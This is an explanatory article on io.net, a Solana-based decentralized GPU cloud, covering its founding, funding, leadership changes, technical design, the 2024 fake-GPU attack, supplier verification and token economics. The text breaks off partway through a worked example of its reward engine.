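# io.net: a decentralized GPU network and the question of governing AI through compute

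## What io.net is, how it began and who has run it

io.net is a company, and a network of computers, that rents out graphics processors for artificial intelligence work. The processors belong to other people: independent data centres, cryptocurrency miners and private individuals, who connect their machines and earn money from them. io.net groups the machines, sells access to them as a cloud service, and settles payments over a blockchain called Solana, partly in a cryptocurrency of its own, the IO token. The network opened to the public in late 2023.

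Some proposals for regulating AI are based on the observation that the largest models need thousands of specialised chips, and that most of these chips sit in the data centres of a few firms that a government can identify. io.net pools chips from many owners in many countries, so it is a useful case for studying how far that approach can reach.

### GPU clouds, and what a DePIN adds

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but GPUs have become the main hardware for training AI models because training also consists largely of simple arithmetic that can run in parallel. A GPU cloud rents out remote access to GPUs over the internet. Customers choose the type and number of chips and pay by the hour. If a job is too large for one chip, the provider links several into a cluster.

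GPUs were in short supply in 2023. HoC Research, a firm that covers crypto projects, attributes the shortage to large language models, which need vast numbers of high-end GPUs to train and run, and to cloud providers that bought as many as they could get. io.net has estimated that AI companies wanted 2.5 times as much capacity as traditional clouds had, and that they waited weeks for some hardware. Because io.net sells a remedy for the shortage, its estimate is best taken as a sign that demand exceeded supply, not as a reliable measure of the gap.

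io.net's answer was a decentralized physical infrastructure network, or DePIN. The provider of an ordinary cloud decides how much hardware to install and pays for it. A DePIN leaves the buying to independent owners and pays them for what they connect. This creates a problem at the start, since customers will not come to a cloud with no machines and owners will not connect machines to a cloud with no customers. A token gets round it for a while. The network creates new tokens and hands them to owners who turn up early, before there is much revenue to share. In *The Incentive Dynamic Engine (IDE)*, a 2026 paper on its token, io.net says that it grew in just this way, and admits the weakness of the method: the owners' income follows the price of the token, so a fall in the price can drive them out and leave customers with less to rent.

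The blockchain does the bookkeeping. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions of which many computers hold copies, so that no single bank or firm keeps the official record. Solana's designers built it for speed. Its co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko had the idea in 2017 of using the passage of time itself to put transactions in order, and Fortune (2022) gives this "proof of history" as a key reason why Solana runs so much faster than Bitcoin or Ethereum. Speed is useful to a business that makes small payments to thousands of owners. (Yakovenko was building deep-learning hardware with a friend at the time, and the two mined cryptocurrency to cover the cost of their GPUs. io.net now names him among its angel investors.)

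According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net hits $1 billion token valuation in latest funding round*, io.net uses Solana to make every job and every payment between supplier and customer publicly visible. A public payment record has some value, but it cannot by itself prove that a GPU did the work or even existed.

### From a trading system to a public network

Ahmad Shadid, the founder of io.net, moved into cloud computing from stock trading. *Company Origins*, a short history in io.net's documentation, says that until June 2022 the company worked only on automated trading systems for US stocks and cryptocurrencies. The software followed more than 1,000 stocks and 150 cryptocurrencies, adjusted its trading algorithms as prices moved, and had to place orders for over 30,000 individual clients within 200 milliseconds of a market event. The team used Ray, an open-source library that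 spreads one program over many computers, and estimates that it cut the time needed to build the system from more than six months to less than 60 days.

Renting an Nvidia A100, a leading AI chip of the period, cost over $80 a day. The system needed more than 50 of them for about 25 days a month, which came to about $100,000 a month, a large sum for a firm without outside investors. So the team began working on how to find cheaper GPUs and pool them.

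This account comes from the company itself, and nothing independent confirms the number of clients or the size of the bill. io.net is also careless with some of the related figures. In the same document, it says AI's need for compute doubles every three months and grows tenfold every 18 months, but doubling every three months would produce 64-fold growth in 18 months.

It is harder to establish when the tool became a public project. io.net traces this to a Solana hackathon in February 2023 and to a "hacker house", a working meet-up for Solana developers, in Austin, Texas. Other accounts put the hackathon in late 2022. The February date fits the Solana Foundation's (2023) rules for its Grizzlython contest, under which teams built their entries between 2 February and 14 March 2023, but this does not establish that Shadid's team took part. The contest drew 813 final projects, and the Solana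 Foundation's *Meet the winners of Solana Grizzlython* (2023) lists neither io.net nor Antbit, the name the project then used, among the prizewinners.

The Austin meeting does not settle the hackathon's date. The Solana Foundation (2022) scheduled a hacker house there for 4 to 9 June 2022, the month in which io.net says its trading-only period ended, and SOL.Ladies, a Solana community group, advertised another for 20 to 24 April 2023. NFTgators' *This AI-Focused Blockchain Startup Moved from a $25k Seed to $30M* (2024) cites the business database Crunchbase for a $25,000 seed round, announced in October 2022, for IO Research, the company behind io.net. If Crunchbase is right, the entry seems to conflict with Grizzlython's rules, which reserved the contest for new projects that had not raised outside capital. February 2023 remains the better-supported date for the hackathon, though the business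 is clearly older.

The next steps are easier to date. In July 2023 the Render Network (2023), which pools GPUs for rendering 3D graphics, put a proposal involving Antbit to its token holders. In the preliminary vote 99.98 per cent were in favour, with about 1.2 million of Render's RNDR tokens behind them, and the final vote ran from 26 July to 1 August. In a profile of io.net written for traders, the crypto exchange Binance (2024) says that the proposal passed and made the company Render's first "open compute client", meaning the first outside service to draw on Render's machines for general computing. (Binance puts this in the second quarter of 2023; Render's own timetable puts it in the third.)

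The partnership gave io.net a way to pay suppliers before it had its own token. According to crypto.news, it set aside 300,000 RNDR, worth about $700,000, for early suppliers, and the total could grow to 1.14 million RNDR, or about $2.6 million, for payment during 2024. io.net announced its public launch on the main stage of Breakpoint, Solana's annual conference, held in Amsterdam from 30 October to 3 November 2023.

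### The Series A and the billion-dollar valuation

In March 2024 IO Research announced that it had raised $30 million in a Series A, a startup's first large round of venture funding. Hack VC led the round, and Multicoin Capital, 6th Man Ventures, Solana Ventures, OKX Ventures, Aptos Labs, Delphi Digital and The Sandbox also invested. NFTgators also lists Animoca Brands and Foresight Ventures, among others. Blockworks' *Funding Wrap* (2024) based its report on io.net's own post on X.

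Two unnamed sources told The Block that the money came in instalments from January onwards. Most investors entered at a token valuation of $500 million, and the last group at $1 billion. Shadid confirmed that the deal combined a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), under which investors pay now for shares they receive later, with warrants that entitle them to tokens. Investors had to hold those tokens for at least a year. The Block discloses that its majority investor is Foresight Ventures, which NFTgators lists among io.net's backers.

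The $500 million and $1 billion figures are fully diluted valuations, meaning the price of one token multiplied by the number that will exist once the network has issued them all. io.net's *IO Coin Allocation* sets that number at 800 million, with 500 million issued at the start and the rest over 20 years as rewards. A $1 billion valuation therefore means a price of $1.25 a token. It doesn't measure how much money investors have put in, since the purchase of even one token at that price implies the same valuation.

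The figure also includes tokens that could not yet be traded. Binance expected only 95 million IO tokens to be in circulation when it listed the token in June 2024, worth about $119 million at $1.25 each. The rest were locked or had not yet been created.

On average, investors paid even less. Binance reports that io.net raised $40 million in two private rounds for 22.65 per cent of the maximum supply, or about 181 million tokens. That is about 22 cents per token, which would value all 800 million at roughly $177 million. The seed investors must have bought very cheaply, and the billion-dollar headline figure reflects only the last and most expensive part of the deal. The company received $30 million from this round and, by subtraction, about $10 million from the seed round. That is hard to reconcile with Crunchbase's $25,000, unless Crunchbase recorded a smaller, earlier investment.

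### Three chief executives

Shadid resigned as chief executive on 9 June 2024, two days before the IO token went on sale. Shadid said on X that his leaving was best for the community and the project's future, Patrick reports in *Ahmad Shadid resigns as CEO of io.net*. He also pledged a million IO tokens to the foundation that supports the network.

The timing suggested other possible explanations. Critics had accused io.net of exaggerating the number of GPUs on its network, and in April an attacker had filled it with fake ones. In March, The Block reported io.net's claim of more than 25,000 GPUs and 40,000 hours of computing since the launch. That works out to an average of 1.6 hours per GPU over about four months. The average is rough, because many of the machines must have joined late, and it doesn't prove that any were missing, but it suggests that customers had used very little of the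 computing power io.net was advertising.

Later counts are hard to compare. Shadid's successor cited about 20,000 "cluster-ready" GPUs on taking over in June. Two months later, io.net claimed "hundreds of thousands" of accessible GPUs in a press release it paid The Daily Hodl to publish. Some of the gap may be due to different definitions, since a registered machine may not be online or able to join a cluster on a given day. A reader who saw only one of these figures could not have known which definition it used.

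Tory Green, until then chief operating officer, took over as CEO. Green had run the Series A fundraising, according to InvestingCube's *io.net Appoints Tory Green as CEO to Accelerate GPU Network Expansion*. The August press release announced a new management team and the aim of replacing Amazon's AWS as the largest cloud provider, though the company had employed only about 50 people in March. It also named Gaurav Sharma, a former vice president of engineering at Binance, as chief technology officer.

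Sharma became chief executive in April 2025 and kept the technology post, according to CryptoSlate's *Gaurav Sharma*. He previously worked at Amazon, eBay and the travel site Agoda. Green moved to the foundation, which he now chairs. Two of Shadid's colleagues from Antbit, Basem Oubah and Saad Mohammed Alenezi, are still listed among io.net's managers, both as co-founders.

As of early December 2026, Sharma still appears to be in charge. The latest dated evidence is Forward Future's author page, *Gaurav Sharma*, which lists him as CEO beside an article dated 1 September 2026. No report of a successor has surfaced since.

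### The company and the foundation

People use the name "io.net" for both the company and the network, but the difference matters when asking who is in control. In *The Currency of AI*, an early description of the project, io.net calls itself the development company, which maintains the network and builds services on it, including IO Cloud for customers and IO Worker for suppliers. The network, which it calls the Internet of GPUs, consists of the suppliers' own machines. io.net promised in the same document that the network would become "progressively decentralized" until its users and operators governed it fully.

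The Internet of GPUs Foundation is a separate body. When the IO token launched, Binance described the foundation's task as handing out grants, which token holders would propose and vote on through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a body whose members vote with their tokens. Even under that plan, token holders would have had a say over the foundation's money and strategy but not over the software that assigns jobs to machines.

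There is little evidence that the voting ever began. Own Your Mind, an anonymous website that grades crypto projects on how decentralized they are, gave io.net 2 points out of 20 for governance in 2026. It found no DAO, no token votes and no procedure for making proposals, and said Sharma, Oubah and Green make all the decisions. An anonymous website is weak evidence, but io.net's own conduct also suggests that there was no voting. When it rewrote the rules for issuing and destroying tokens, it published a draft in December 2025, invited comments and adopted some of them, but left most of the text unchanged. The final paper mentions no vote.

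The company controls the network's infrastructure even more tightly, if Own Your Mind is right about the technical details. io.net's central servers schedule jobs, set up clusters and check suppliers' hardware, and the software that suppliers install is closed-source. The GPUs may be in more than 138 countries, but the network would stop if those servers went down.

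## How io.net turns scattered GPUs into a cloud service, and how its rivals differ

### From an idle GPU to a running job

A supplier opens an account and installs the IO Worker software on a Windows, Mac or Linux machine. The worker logs in to io.net and waits for customers' jobs, which it runs in Docker containers. These are packages that hold a program together with everything it needs, so that it behaves the same on any computer. While the worker waits, the supplier has to leave the machine otherwise idle, and io.net tests the hardware every hour.

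A working GPU can drop off the network if io.net's account service no longer recognises it. In May 2025 io.net warned suppliers that some older login tokens expired after 365 days, and that a worker with an expired token could go offline.

To customers, io.net looks like any other cloud service. They can open an account with just an email address. In IO Cloud, they pick a GPU model from a list that gives each machine's price, memory, location and supplier, then choose how many to rent and for how long. They can pay by card or with prepaid credits, the IO token or USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. io.net's servers then reserve and set up the machines, and the customer logs in remotely and runs the job. When the rental ends, io.net cuts off access and pays the supplier in IO or USDC.

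Many suppliers' machines sit behind a firewall or home router that blocks incoming connections. io.net gets around this with a reverse tunnel, without anyone having to reconfigure a router. Firewalls usually allow outgoing connections, so the supplier's machine connects to an io.net server. The customer connects to the same server, which relays traffic between the two.

The machines in a cluster connect over a mesh VPN, a private network that links every computer directly to every other. io.net advertises "ultra-low latency", meaning very short delays. The mesh avoids the delay of routing data through a central hub, but speed is still limited by suppliers' broadband and by the distance between machines, for example between Canada and Germany.

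### How Ray divides the work

For jobs that need several machines, io.net built its service on Ray, the open-source library its founders had used for their trading system. IO-SDK, its modified version of Ray, is based on Ray 2.3.0, released in early 2023.

A Ray cluster has one head node, which runs the customer's main program, and a number of workers. The programmer marks each function that can run elsewhere with `@ray.remote`. When the program calls one of these functions, Ray sends it to a worker with spare capacity and immediately gives the program a reference to the future result. The program can then keep handing out work and use the references to fetch results when it needs them. Programs that haven't been adapted in this way don't benefit from the extra machines.

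io.net's own tutorial trains a small neural network to recognise items of clothing in pictures. Each of two workers holds a copy of the network and takes 16 images from every batch of 32. It works out how the network should change to label its images better, the workers combine their corrections, and both move on to the next batch with identical networks. After ten passes through the data, the network labels 87 per cent of the test images correctly.

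### When a machine fails

If a worker drops out, the head node marks it as unreachable and can give its tasks to another worker, provided the customer's program tells it to retry. According to *IOG Architecture*, io.net's description of these clusters, last revised around the start of 2025, the private network is fixed when the cluster starts, so no replacement can join later. The cluster then has to finish the job with fewer machines.

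Losing the head node is worse, because the whole cluster becomes unreachable. io.net called this a single point of failure and planned to spread head nodes across several partner data centres. That would stop one power cut from bringing down every customer at once, but each cluster would still depend on a single machine. io.net does not appear to have announced a fuller fix for Ray clusters since, yet it claimed in a June 2026 press release that decentralized networks have "no single points of failure".

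The head node has also been a security problem. *IOG Architecture* records that io.net switched off two ways of sending work to the head node from outside because of ShadowRay, a series of attacks on Ray clusters that accepted jobs from strangers without requiring a password.

Customers who use Kubernetes, the standard system for running containers on many machines, are better protected. io.net gives each Kubernetes cluster three control machines without GPUs, in a separate cloud, so the cluster can survive losing one of them. By default, the customer's applications can also run on the control machines. io.net warns that these applications may interfere with the control machines and supplies a command to keep them off. Ray has become less prominent. The self-service menu now offers only virtual machines and containers, and customers who want a Ray cluster ask io.net's staff to set one up.

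### What the company runs itself

io.net describes its system as seven layers: the website, security, programming interfaces, a backend, a database, a task queue and the infrastructure. Suppliers' hardware appears only in the last. The backend keeps track of suppliers, clusters and customers and does the billing, and the records go into an ordinary Postgres database. For storage, io.net lists Amazon S3, a product of the same AWS that it hopes to overtake.

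This bears out much of what Own Your Mind said about central control. The arrangement resembles a taxi app whose drivers own their cars.

### Why distance matters more for training than for inference

GPUs that train a model together exchange corrections after every batch and may sit idle until the exchange is over, so the speed of the link between them matters a great deal. *Demystifying Cost-Efficiency in LLM Serving over Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025), an academic study that used rented machines, gives typical figures. GPUs exchanged data at 300 gigabytes a second inside a data-centre server and at 60 inside a workstation or consumer server. Between servers, the link carried 5 gigabits a second, or about 0.6 gigabytes, which is 480 times slower than inside a data-centre server.

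The effect shows even in the clothing example, whose network has about 670,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes), or 2.7 megabytes at four bytes each. Ten passes through 60,000 images in batches of 32 require 18,750 exchanges. Moving the data for all of them would take a fraction of a second inside a good server, about 80 seconds over the 5-gigabit link, and more than an hour over a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

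A language model with 7 billion parameters is about ten thousand times larger. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange of updates involves 14 gigabytes, which takes 22 seconds at 5 gigabits a second and almost 19 minutes at 100 megabits. GPUs scattered around the world would therefore sit idle for most of an ordinary training run. Newer training methods ease the problem by exchanging updates less often.

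Inference, the running of a finished model, can tolerate slow links as long as the model fits on one machine. Each request is independent, and only the question and the answer have to travel. io.net reported in November 2026 that it had cut the data it sends for each token (a word or part of a word) from 364 bytes to 7.5, so an answer of 1,000 tokens is now 7.5 kilobytes. A slow link delays the answer slightly but doesn't leave the GPU idle. Rendering separate frames of a film and trying many settings of a small model at once can also be done over slow links. But if a model is too big for one machine, its parts must exchange intermediate results for every token, and slow links become a problem again.

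### Selling inference

io.net's later products lean towards the work that suits it. IO Intelligence lets customers use open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to run, through a programming interface. io.net also sells access to such models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends each request to one of many competing providers according to price, speed and reliability.

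In June 2026 io.net said in a press release that it was processing "over 4 billion tokens" a day, but the same release also said "up to 4 billion". Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), which tracks the OpenRouter marketplace, estimated that io.net processed 2.5 billion tokens on 26 August and billed about $307 for the day. That put io.net 64th by billings among the 82 providers with measurable use. Even 4 billion tokens a day would be small for the marketplace, where Vantage put the fifteenth-largest provider at about 610 billion a day by 27 November.

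The token counts are more reliable than the dollar figures, which Vantage's *Methodology* estimates by multiplying counts from OpenRouter's public pages by list prices, ignoring discounts by default. Where it has no data on how tokens are split between questions and answers, which are priced differently, it assumes 80% are in questions and 20% in answers. Neither the counts nor the dollar figures include io.net's direct sales.

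io.net now uses AI to compete for this traffic. A system called Agora, which two of its engineers described in November 2026, gathers data every hour from five sources. A small group of language models then argues over what to change, and Agora posts one recommendation for the staff.

### Larger customers and the robotics job

io.net seems to earn most of its money outside OpenRouter. In the same June press release, it announced an $8 million contract, its largest so far, with an unnamed business customer. It said the contract would add about $650,000 a month to network earnings, which implies a term of about a year. At the August rate, OpenRouter would bring in roughly $9,300 a month, about a seventieth as much. No independent source confirms the contract, but if io.net's figure is right, the network's income depends heavily on one customer.

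The best-documented job is a 2025 robotics project, which io.net describes in *How io.net Cut AI Research Costs 92.8% for Frodobots-UC Berkeley Breakthrough* (2025). Frodobots, a startup in Singapore, had more than 2,000 hours of recordings from robots that people had steered remotely through city streets. A lab at the University of California, Berkeley, used the recordings to train a navigation model, which succeeded in 85.7 per cent of trials, against 33.3 per cent for the baseline methods. The job took 12,696 GPU-hours, including one uninterrupted ten-day run.

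That total is eight GPUs multiplied by the 66 days of the rental, so it measures how long the laboratory had the machines, not how hard it used them. The GPUs were H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of the period, on dedicated hardware. Catherine Glossop, one of the researchers, compared the arrangement to having a machine in the lab. The rental is good evidence that io.net can supply a reliable server for two months, but no evidence that it can train a model on GPUs in different places.

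The saving of 92.8 per cent should also be treated with some caution. io.net priced the job at $11,299, or 89 cents per GPU-hour, against $156,034, or $12.29, on AWS. But io.net sponsored the computing, so the price it set did not have to cover its costs or attract a paying customer. Frodobots and io.net also share an investor, Solana Ventures.

io.net has published other case studies, on the image generator Leonardo.ai and the music app Wondera among others. Many of its announced partners are crypto projects, such as the storage network Filecoin.

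### Agent Cloud and confidential computing

Agent Cloud, which io.net introduced in early 2026, lets AI agents rent hardware. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A user can tell a coding agent to find the cheapest cluster of four H100s and start a program on it, and the agent does so through io.net's interface. The agent uses the user's access key, so io.net still has an account holder to charge. The company has given no usage figures.

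In any network of strangers' machines, the owner of a machine might read the customer's data or copy the model. Confidential computing addresses this risk. On request, io.net provides virtual machines whose processors keep memory encrypted even while a program is running. The customer can also check the GPU. Nvidia builds a secret key into each chip at the factory. The customer's software sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip returns signed evidence of the state of its firmware, and the software compares this evidence with Nvidia's reference values. The check takes about 30 seconds.

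A pass means the chip is genuine and nobody has altered its firmware. It doesn't cover the security of the network or the building. io.net offers the service only on data-centre chips (the H100, H200 and B200), so customers who rent someone's gaming card can't use it. The encryption is also meant to keep out io.net itself, and the company's marketing lists government subpoenas among the dangers to data on ordinary clouds.

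### The consumer-GPU study

Gaming cards are the hardware that most clearly sets a network like io.net apart from a conventional cloud. In 2025 io.net published a study claiming that these cards could cut the cost of inference by up to 75 per cent. The study compared Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, with the H100. According to OwnYourAI's summary for business readers, *Idle Consumer GPUs as a Complement to Enterprise Hardware for LLM Inference*, it measured speed, delay and cost per million tokens for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

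The trade journalist Joe Peck reports in *Study finds consumer GPUs can cut AI inference costs* that clusters of four RTX 4090 gaming cards produced 62 to 78 per cent as many tokens as H100 hardware at about half the running cost. Their lowest cost was between 11.1 and 14.9 cents per million tokens. The H100 began 99 per cent of its answers within 55 milliseconds, even under heavier load, while the gaming cards suited jobs that could tolerate delays of 200 to 500 milliseconds. The H100 also used less energy per token.

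On these figures, half the cost for 62 to 78 per cent of the output makes each token 19 to 36 per cent cheaper, not 75 per cent. The 75 per cent saving is best read as the most favourable case. It applies to batch jobs and other work that can wait, and assumes there is enough of that work to keep the cards busy.

The study's benchmarks ran on io.net's own platform, and its lead author, Aline Almeida, is head of research at the foundation behind the IO token. The study did pass peer review for a conference on AI and blockchain. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the wider field, cites it, but that does not independently confirm its results. The general idea does have independent support. *Demystifying Cost-Efficiency in LLM Serving over Heterogeneous GPUs* is based on the observation that different requests strain memory and processing differently,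 so a mixture of GPU types can serve them more cheaply than a single type.

It is less clear whether io.net can profit from this. Vantage's August estimate implies billings of about 12 cents per million tokens, close to the study's lowest production cost. The comparison is rough, since the models and the mix of questions and answers may differ, but it doesn't suggest a comfortable margin.

### Akash, Render and Gensyn

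Three rival networks also use other people's GPUs, and they differ from io.net mainly in who makes the decisions. The table describes their designs as of 2025. All three were still developing, so details may have changed.

| Network | What it sells | How it sets prices | How it checks work | Who can refuse or stop a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| io.net | Virtual machines, containers, clusters and inference | io.net lists prices by device | Hourly hardware tests | io.net; a supplier can also disconnect |
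| Akash | Space for containers on providers' machines | Providers bid for each job | Auditors vouch for providers; customers judge the results | Each provider, for its own machines |
| Render | Mainly 3D rendering | Standard rates per unit of GPU work | Customers inspect the finished frames | Mainly the operators of the system that assigns jobs |
| Gensyn | Machine-learning work, on a test network | No real price yet | Suppliers repeat the work, and a referee settles disputes | By design, no central party |

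Akash is io.net's closest competitor. On Akash, a customer describes the job and the most they will pay, providers make offers, and the customer chooses one. A provider that dislikes a job can decline to bid or end the lease later, but it can't stop another provider from taking the job. On io.net, the company can close the customer's account.

Render's work is the easiest to check, because an artist can see whether a frame is right. A customer who trains a model can't tell by looking whether a supplier did all the calculations. Gensyn set out to solve this problem by having several suppliers do the same work. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step on which they disagree and repeats only that step. This requires different GPUs to give the same answer down to the last digit. They normally don't, so Gensyn had to write special software to make them agree. The method also means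 paying for some of the work more than once.

Comparable sales figures exist only for inference. In a June press release, io.net called itself the leading provider on OpenRouter among networks of this kind. That may have been true in June, but on 26 August Vantage counted 26.1 billion tokens for AkashML, Akash's inference service, about ten times io.net's total. AkashML's estimated billings were $11,500.

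Newer firms also want to use idle gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, from September 2026, describes two of them, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, and an established rival, Salad, which lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day. Both startups are targeting smaller open models, and neither has yet shown that the business can make a profit. Evolving Edge distributes its jobs with Ray, the software central to io.net's original service, so Ray gives io.net little protection from competitors.

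## How io.net checks and pays its GPU suppliers

io.net was rewarding suppliers before it had much work for their machines. In early 2024, when the IO token did not yet exist, they earned points towards an airdrop, a free grant of tokens to early participants. A machine could collect points without a customer, so a fake GPU was worth money for as long as io.net failed to spot it.

### The April 2024 attack

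Large numbers of fake GPUs appeared around 18 April 2024, the day io.net promised to exclude them. Shadid later said that about 1.8 million had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. No outsider seems to have confirmed the number. Some of the fakes were virtual GPUs, which are software that imitates hardware. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* mentions that people were buying and selling them.

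On 25 April someone used leaked user IDs to alter the network's device records, so its public explorer showed machines that did not exist. On the same day io.net took the snapshot that would decide the first season's rewards. It also tightened security, and suppliers had to restart and update their software before they could rejoin. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) explains that machines that had not updated could no longer report that they were online, and that the displayed number of active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000. Some honest suppliers disappeared from the count along with the fake machines, around the time of the rewards snapshot.

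By then, users on X were questioning the numbers. The best known was Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive, who posted conflicting counts of the GPUs available on io.net. The company's chief strategy officer, who goes by Hushky, admitted "We fucked up". Hushky also hinted that Shkreli had personal motives, in reply to a claim that Shkreli was about to launch a competitor. Shadid published a post-mortem on 28 April and announced a second season of rewards for May.

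The attack explains why the explorer displayed hundreds of thousands of machines in late April, but it does little to explain io.net's claim in March that it had more than 25,000 GPUs. After the clean-up, Shadid counted about 12,000 that were real, active and able to join a cluster. Part of the difference must be real machines that had not yet reconnected, and part may be fakes that io.net had missed in March. No public information shows how large each part was.

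Protos reports that io.net, in its first attempt at a clean-up, tested the machines on display and declared 120,000 of them verified, then found that cheats had beaten this test as well. The final count included only a tenth of the "verified" machines.

Hushky defended the company by saying that the network was serving tens of thousands of compute hours a month. But 12,000 GPUs running continuously would provide about 8.6 million GPU-hours a month. If a compute hour means one GPU for one hour, even 100,000 compute hours would have used little more than 1 per cent of that capacity.

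### The hourly test

io.net now tests every available device once an hour with a puzzle of the kind that Bitcoin miners solve. The system sends the device a challenge, and the device has to find a number, called a nonce, that turns the challenge into a result with a certain pattern, such as a set number of zeros at the start. The only way to find one is to try number after number, which takes real computing power. Checking an answer takes a single calculation, so io.net can test thousands of machines cheaply.

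Two GPU models may solve such puzzles at about the same speed, so an owner could pass off the cheaper one as the more expensive one. The system therefore also checks that the device has as much video memory as its owner reported. If it does and the puzzle answer is right, io.net marks the device as verified until the next round.

Honest owners sometimes fail the test. According to io.net's *What is Proof-of-Work?*, the usual reasons are old drivers, another program using the memory, or more than three GPUs in a Windows machine. Owners can also fail by chance, because the search is random and may run past the time limit. The test can put a load on the machine for up to 15 minutes every hour, and none of that work is useful to customers.

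Passing the puzzle is decent evidence that a device with roughly the stated speed and memory was switched on during that hour, but it doesn't show whether anyone has rented the device, whether its internet connection is good, or whether it will still be available the next day. A second check, which io.net calls proof of timelock, partly addresses availability by confirming that the machine stays online for a set period. io.net does not run the puzzle on rented machines, presumably because it would slow down customers' jobs, so it relies on customers to notice weak hardware during a rental.

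The rewards also depended very little on whether customers used a device. io.net gave each device a score and shared out new tokens in proportion. Under the formula in *Block Rewards*, the type and number of processors determined almost all of the score. Being hired added half a point, if that entry is a simple yes or no, while the example device on the same page scores 8,150. A supplier with no customers could therefore earn almost the same reward as one with the same hardware that was always busy.

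### How many GPUs?

io.net has counted its machines in several ways. A registered machine has an account and the software. A verified machine has passed the hardware test, and a cluster-ready one can also work on a job with others. None of these need have a paying customer.

The recent claims are the vaguest. In December 2025 io.net said its network had handled leases "across tens of thousands of GPUs" (Knowles, 2025, *Io.net unveils dynamic token model for DePIN AI GPUs*). In *The Incentive Dynamic Engine (IDE)*, the company claims tens of thousands of suppliers in 138 countries. If both are right, the average supplier has only a few GPUs, which is odd for a network that rents out data-centre hardware. io.net may be counting each machine as a supplier.

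| Date | Number | What io.net was counting |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | More than 25,000 | GPUs, with no definition |
| April 2024 | About 600,000 | Active connections on display, mostly fake |
| April 2024 | 120,000 | Machines that passed the first clean-up test |
| April 2024 | About 12,000 | Real, active GPUs able to join a cluster |
| June 2024 | About 20,000 | "Cluster-ready" GPUs |
| August 2024 | "Hundreds of thousands" | "Accessible" GPUs |
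| December 2025 | "Tens of thousands" | GPUs behind its leases |
| 2026 | "Tens of thousands" | Suppliers |

The table has no row for rented GPUs because io.net doesn't seem to publish that number, but its income allows a rough estimate. CoinDesk Research (2026), in a report that io.net commissioned, puts the network's earnings since March 2026 at about $35,000 to $36,000 a day. At 89 cents an hour, the price io.net set for the Berkeley robotics project, $36,000 would rent about 1,700 H100s around the clock. The number could be higher if customers mostly rent cheaper cards, or lower if they pay more than that sponsored price, but it is likely to be far below the numbers io.net advertises. The $8 million enterprise contract would account for about 60 per cent of these earnings, if the daily average already includes it.

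The income figures also don't match very well. Knowles reports that io.net claimed more than $20 million in leases "since June", presumably June 2025. That would be over $100,000 a day, about three times the 2026 average. The business may have shrunk, or the earlier figure may be the full value of contracts signed and the later one the money received.

### The token launch

The IO token began trading on 11 June 2024, two days after Shadid resigned. Before that, Binance gave away 20 million IO through Launchpool, a scheme that rewards customers with a new token for locking up coins they already own. For four days from 7 June, customers who had passed an identity check could lock up BNB, Binance's own coin, or FDUSD, a coin pegged to the dollar.

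Each day, BNB stakers shared 4.25 million IO and FDUSD stakers shared 750,000, according to Binance's *What you should know about io.net*. The pools were fixed, so each person's share fell as more people joined. Binance also capped each user's hourly earnings. Someone who held a hundred-thousandth of the BNB pool throughout would have received 170 IO. Launchpool gave the token many holders at once, but they received it for staking BNB or FDUSD and did not have to supply a GPU.

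io.net held back 300 million tokens, 37.5 per cent of the maximum, for later release to suppliers and to people who stake IO on suppliers' machines. Of the 500 million created at launch, about 181 million went to the private investors and 20 million to Launchpool, leaving roughly 300 million for the core team, research and ecosystem development, and the community. The number in circulation grew from 95 million at launch to 429 million on 30 November 2026, according to CoinGecko's *io.net*, with more to unlock.

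The IO token's price peaked at $6.44 on 12 June 2024, the day after the listing, according to CoinMarketCap's *io.net price*. Solana Compass' *IO (IO) Token Price* lists a close of 8.4 cents on 4 December 2026, almost 99 per cent below the peak. At that price, even the private investors, who paid about 22 cents on average, would be selling at a loss.

The fall has also weakened one of io.net's defences against fakes. Suppliers had to stake a deposit of IO to qualify for rewards, such as 400 IO for a machine with a gaming card. That deposit was worth almost $2,600 at the peak price. If the same rule still applies, it is now worth about $34, which would hardly deter a serious cheat.

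### The original emissions schedule

Under the launch plan, io.net would release reward tokens over 20 years, starting with 3.33 million in July 2024, an annual rate of 8 per cent of the initial supply. The monthly release would then fall by about 1 per cent each month, to roughly 290,000 tokens in the last month.

(The formula in io.net's *Monthly Token Emission Schedule* is wrong, though its table is right. The formula applies each month's rate to the growing total supply, which would produce about 910 million tokens and break the cap. The table in effect applies the rate to the original 500 million, and this does come to 300 million new tokens over 240 months.)

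According to *IO Tokenomics*, io.net also planned to use revenue to buy tokens and burn (destroy) them. The fees it lists are small. The renter and supplier each pay 0.25 per cent of the price of a job, plus 2 per cent if they use USDC instead of IO. On a $100 job paid for entirely in USDC, the fees total $4.50.

Under the schedule, io.net released the same number of tokens regardless of customer demand, and suppliers' dollar earnings depended on the token's price.

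### The Incentive Dynamic Engine

On 11 June 2026 io.net switched to a new system, the Incentive Dynamic Engine, which starts from a dollar amount and works back to tokens. Every hour it calculates what the network owes its suppliers:

*H = N(ROI + Z)*

*N* is the number of active GPUs, *ROI* is the target return for each, and *Z* is the running cost. The engine then compares this with *R*, the revenue from customers:

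*ψ = R/H*

io.net calls ψ the sustainability ratio. Above 1, customers are paying more than enough to cover the suppliers. Below 1, the engine makes up the difference from two reserves. It draws first on the Reward Vault, which io.net fills with newly released tokens, and then on the Fee Vault, which holds money from customers.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 GPUs are active, each with a target return of 20 cents an hour and a running cost of 30 cents an hour. io.net owes its suppliers 1,000 × ($0.20 + $0.30) = $500 an hour. If a token costs 10 cents, that is 5,000 IO. Suppose also that io.net releases 1,500 new tokens an hour.

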